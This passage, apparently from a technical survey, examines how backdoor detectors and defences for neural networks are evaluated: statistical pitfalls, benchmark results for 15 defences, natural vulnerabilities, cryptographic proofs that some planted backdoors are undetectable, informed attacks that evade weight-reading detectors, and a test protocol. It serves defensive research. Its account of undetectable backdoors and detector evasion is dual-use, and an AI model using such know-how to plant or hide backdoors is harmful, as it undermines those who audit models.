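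Even without deliberate adjustment, picking the best of many versions inflates a score. For a detector that only guesses, the standard error of the AUROC on $m$ backdoored and $n$ clean models is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}.$$

With 20 clean and 20 backdoored models, the AUROC of a detector that guesses at random has a standard deviation of 0.092, and the best of 20 such detectors, guessing independently, would have an AUROC of about 0.67 on average. Choosing the best of 20 versions of a real detector usually inflates the AUROC less, because the versions resemble one another. A fair estimate of the chosen version's AUROC has to come from models that weren't used to choose it.

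A detector's own settings also affect its verdicts. Reese and colleagues retrained one object-detection scanner with 128 different learning rates for its decision trees and ran each version on 119 models. About 10% of the 15,232 verdicts were wrong. When they varied the number of trees instead, 6% were wrong. For most settings, the ranges of values that produced right and wrong verdicts overlapped, so a user couldn't avoid the errors by staying within a safe range.

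Some detectors learn the wrong feature. The linear probes did well even on the input embeddings, before any layer of the model had processed the prompt, probably because they had learned to recognise the trigger word. When the clean prompts contained a decoy word, probes on the embeddings did no better than guessing. Adding decoys to clean prompts is a simple way to test whether a detector responds to the backdoor or to any unusual word.

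### What published evaluations leave out

Many of the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed lack basic checks. About 73% relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while around 20% used ImageNet-1K, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. About 58% considered an attacker who knows the defence, and only about 5% reported running time. The five attacks tested most often all date from 2021 or earlier.

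Abad and colleagues then ran 15 defences themselves, in more than 3,000 experiments with five attacks. The defences, which included data filters, input filters and repairs, all used their default settings. The table gives average results, in per cent, for seven of the defences on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, no poisoned data | ASR, 0.5% poisoned | ASR, 20% poisoned |
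| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadExpert | 82.4 | 66.8 | 98.7 |
| PDB | 71.6 | 34.3 | 20.7 |
| Spectral signatures | 69.1 | 41.4 | 95.3 |
| NAD | 68.3 | 32.0 | 25.0 |
| I-BAU | 39.6 | 24.6 | 26.2 |
| Metasift | 12.6 | 8.3 | 68.3 |
| AIBD | 3.6 | 0.0 | 23.1 |

A paper that reported only ASR would rank AIBD first at the lower poisoning rate, but AIBD leaves a model that gets fewer than one in 25 ordinary images right, even when nobody has attacked it.

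The two ASR columns aren't strictly comparable because the 20% column excludes an attack called Narcissus. Narcissus poisons only images of the target class and keeps their correct labels, so in CIFAR-100 it can't poison more than 1% of the data. A low ASR at 0.5% may also mean that the attack was weak even without a defence, so an evaluation should include the undefended ASR.

A defence's results on one dataset did not reliably predict its results on another. Metasift ruined the CIFAR-100 models but was the only defence that worked on ImageNet-1K, where it kept the ASR at about 1% or less and clean accuracy at roughly 66% to 80%.

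To measure consistency, Abad and colleagues calculated how far each defence's ASR on a dataset lay from its average over all the datasets. For $E$ experiments and $D$ datasets, the score is

$$\frac{1}{E\,D}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\bigl|\,\mathrm{ASR}_{e,i}-\overline{\mathrm{ASR}}_{e}\,\bigr|.$$

Three defences scored well, close to zero, but on ImageNet-1K two of them reduced clean accuracy to almost nothing and the third failed completely. A defence that breaks every model has a consistently low attack success rate, so this score is useful only alongside clean accuracy.

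The researchers also repeated one experiment ten times for each defence, using a patch trigger on 0.5% of the images. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success rate (ASR) varied widely between runs for more than half of them. A single run might therefore make a defence look more effective than it usually is.

A separate case study tested the scanners Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN on sets of ten backdoored models. The scanners detected working patch backdoors on several architectures, along with those from an attack called AdvDoor, but missed working backdoors from another attack, Narcissus. On average, they did slightly better on ResNet-18, part of the network family that papers use most. Narcissus and AdvDoor rarely worked on MNIST, so a scanner that reported those models as clean was not necessarily wrong.

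BAN had done well on every kind of trigger in its developers' comparison. The Narcissus result shows why an evaluation needs a kind of trigger the developers didn't choose. The evaluation also needs clean models to measure false alarms.

A user can't apply a defence that takes too long or needs too much memory. Three of the defences failed to finish some runs within ten hours, and some runs failed after using more than 300 GB of memory. Some defences took longer on clean models than on backdoored ones, and users will mostly scan clean models, so an evaluation should time both.

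### Natural weaknesses in clean models

Clean models can have trigger-like weaknesses that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans, though they came to prefer "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies intent. In one of their examples, a classifier of aerial photographs learns to associate football pitches with schools, so it might label a military base with a pitch as a school. Someone could exploit this mistake by building a pitch, without tampering with the model.

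For 12 TrojAI rounds, the researchers took each team's best detector and listed the clean models that at least half of these detectors wrongly flagged. These models made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine rounds and 1% to 3% in the other three. They had often received more adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs to make a model more robust. In one text round, half of them came from just one of the 11 datasets used, a set of grocery reviews.

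Agreement between detectors is less convincing when they share a weakness. If four detectors each had a 5% false-positive rate and their errors were independent, at least two would flag the same clean model only 1.4% of the time. Detectors that share a weakness will agree on a false alarm far more often.

To test whether clean models respond to trigger-like patterns, Reese and colleagues searched for patches that changed the class predicted by traffic-sign classifiers. Large patches often worked on both clean and backdoored models. The most relevant patches covered 5% to 15% of the sign, like the triggers TrojAI had planted. In backdoored models, some of these had an attack success rate (ASR) above 80%, and most of those looked similar to the planted trigger.

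After the researchers excluded patches that matched a planted backdoor's source or target class, clean and backdoored models gave similar results. None of the remaining small patches had an attack success rate (ASR) above 80%, while the planted triggers worked almost every time.

The researchers concluded that natural weaknesses had not distorted the programme's scores. That is reasonable for this round, but only one of its 108 clean models was on the list of common false alarms, so the experiment can't explain the false alarms in rounds where they were frequent. The programme also didn't measure whether detectors falsely flag clean models more often when their weaknesses are worse.

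Another of their methods looks for natural weaknesses by comparing errors on images of the same class under two conditions, such as different times of day. If the error rates are $p$ and $p'$ on $n$ and $n'$ images, and $p^*$ is the error rate on both sets together, the score is

$$z=\frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}.$$

In a classifier of satellite images, $z$ was −14.3 for military facilities photographed between 8 and 9 in the morning, compared with the rest of the day. This value may overstate the effect, because $z$ grows with the number of images and the analysis kept the most extreme result from many time windows. The method also assumes that attributes such as time of day and location are independent, which may not be true here. A high score is a reason to investigate further, but an attacker may have no way to exploit any weakness behind it.

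There is less evidence about language models. Reese and colleagues describe how a model might learn a harmful stereotype that certain wording brings out, but they tested only planted triggers in their language-model experiments.

A high flip rate on fresh inputs shows that a recovered trigger works, but not that anyone planted it. Trying the trigger on other models trained for the same task can help explain why it works. If it also works on models trained on independent data, the weakness probably comes from the task or the training method. If it works only on models trained on the suspect model's training data, that data may be poisoned, or it may contain a misleading pattern by accident.

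An attacker can exploit a natural weakness as well as a planted backdoor, so the user may want to reject or repair the model either way. Whether someone planted the weakness matters more when deciding whether to trust the supplier's other models.

### What undetectability proofs rule out

No amount of testing can show that a detector finds every possible backdoor. Khilar summarises a line of cryptographic work which proves that some are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker can plant backdoors in certain two-layer networks that no efficient test can find, even with full access to the weights. For every efficient test $D$,

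$$\Pr[D(W_{\mathrm{backdoored}})=1]-\Pr[D(W_{\mathrm{clean}})=1]\approx 0.$$

The two probabilities are the test's true-positive and false-positive rates, so the test can't do noticeably better than guessing.

The theorem covers networks built on random Fourier features or random ReLU units. Roughly, the attacker replaces random weights with ones that contain a hidden structure but look just as random. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve two problems, continuous learning with errors and sparse principal component analysis. Both involve finding a hidden pattern in data that otherwise look like noise. Cryptographers widely believe that suitable versions of these problems are hard, but nobody has proved it.

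Later work studies models closer to the ones people download. Khilar reports that Choudhary and colleagues extended this kind of undetectability to pretrained convolutional networks and Vision Transformers. Bogdanov and colleagues obtained a stronger guarantee for a class of deep feedforward networks, in which even a tester with unlimited computing power can't detect the backdoor from the weights. These proofs also limit trigger recovery, because anyone who recovered a working trigger could detect the backdoor by trying it on the model.

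All of them assume an attacker who constructs the weights. Kaneko, whom Khilar also cites, argues that training on poisoned data is different. To respond to a trigger, a model needs an internal rule that recognises it. Poisoned data can only install a rule that is learnable from examples, and Kaneko argues that someone with the weights can reconstruct such a rule.

Kaneko's argument is encouraging for users who start from a trusted model and worry about their fine-tuning data. It is less reassuring for someone who downloads an encoder or adapter, because the supplier could have constructed the weights in any way. It is also about what is possible in principle, so existing scanners may still miss a backdoor that came from poisoned data.

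Informed attackers widen that gap. Khilar regards the method's success at reading triggers from weights as support for Kaneko's view, but Khilar's own attacks defeated three successive rules for choosing which weights to read. The final rule withstood several informed attackers but failed against others.

These proofs don't affect checks of where a file came from. For example, comparing a download with the publisher's checksum can reveal that someone has altered the file, even if the backdoor itself can't be recognised, but it doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker.

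### A test protocol

This protocol is for a model scanner, but most of it also applies to filters.

1. **Fix the rules in advance.** Write down the threshold, the detector's settings and what counts as a detection before scanning any test models. Set the threshold on separate clean models.
2. **Make clean fine-tunes by several recipes.** Vary the learning rate, the number of epochs, the dataset and the choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA, and report the false-positive rate for each recipe. Suppose five recipes supply 60 clean models each, and all 12 false alarms come from one recipe. The overall rate is 4%, but a user of that recipe faces 20%.
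3. **Include weak and strong backdoors.** Use several poisoning rates and training strengths, with some backdoors that work only occasionally and some that stay dormant until fine-tuning. Measure each flip rate against that of a clean model, to confirm that there is a backdoor to find, and report detection separately for each strength.
4. **Hold back whole types of trigger.** New patches don't test whether a detector built for patches can find anything else. For images, keep back a type such as warping or a faint whole-image pattern. For text, keep back a writing style or topic. Add decoys to the clean models' training data.
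5. **Ask someone who knows the detector to evade it.** Report the ASR and clean accuracy of the models that escape, because an evasion that ruins the backdoor is much less serious than one that costs the attacker nothing.
6. **Repeat the scans, and record time and memory.** Give the spread of results as well as the average, for clean and backdoored models alike.
7. **Use the final test set once.** If the results lead to a change in the detector, the new version needs new test models.

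If computing power is limited, more models are usually worth more than repeated scans. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the detector flags backdoored model $i$ in any one run. With $m$ models and $r$ independent runs on each, the variance of the measured true-positive rate is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{m}+\frac{\operatorname{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{m\,r}.$$

Scanning the same models repeatedly reduces only the error from run-to-run variation in the detector. If a detector catches the same half of all backdoors on every run and misses the rest, its detection rate measured on ten backdoored models has a standard error of 16 percentage points, whether each model is scanned once or a hundred times. Scanning 100 models once each would reduce the standard error to 5 points.
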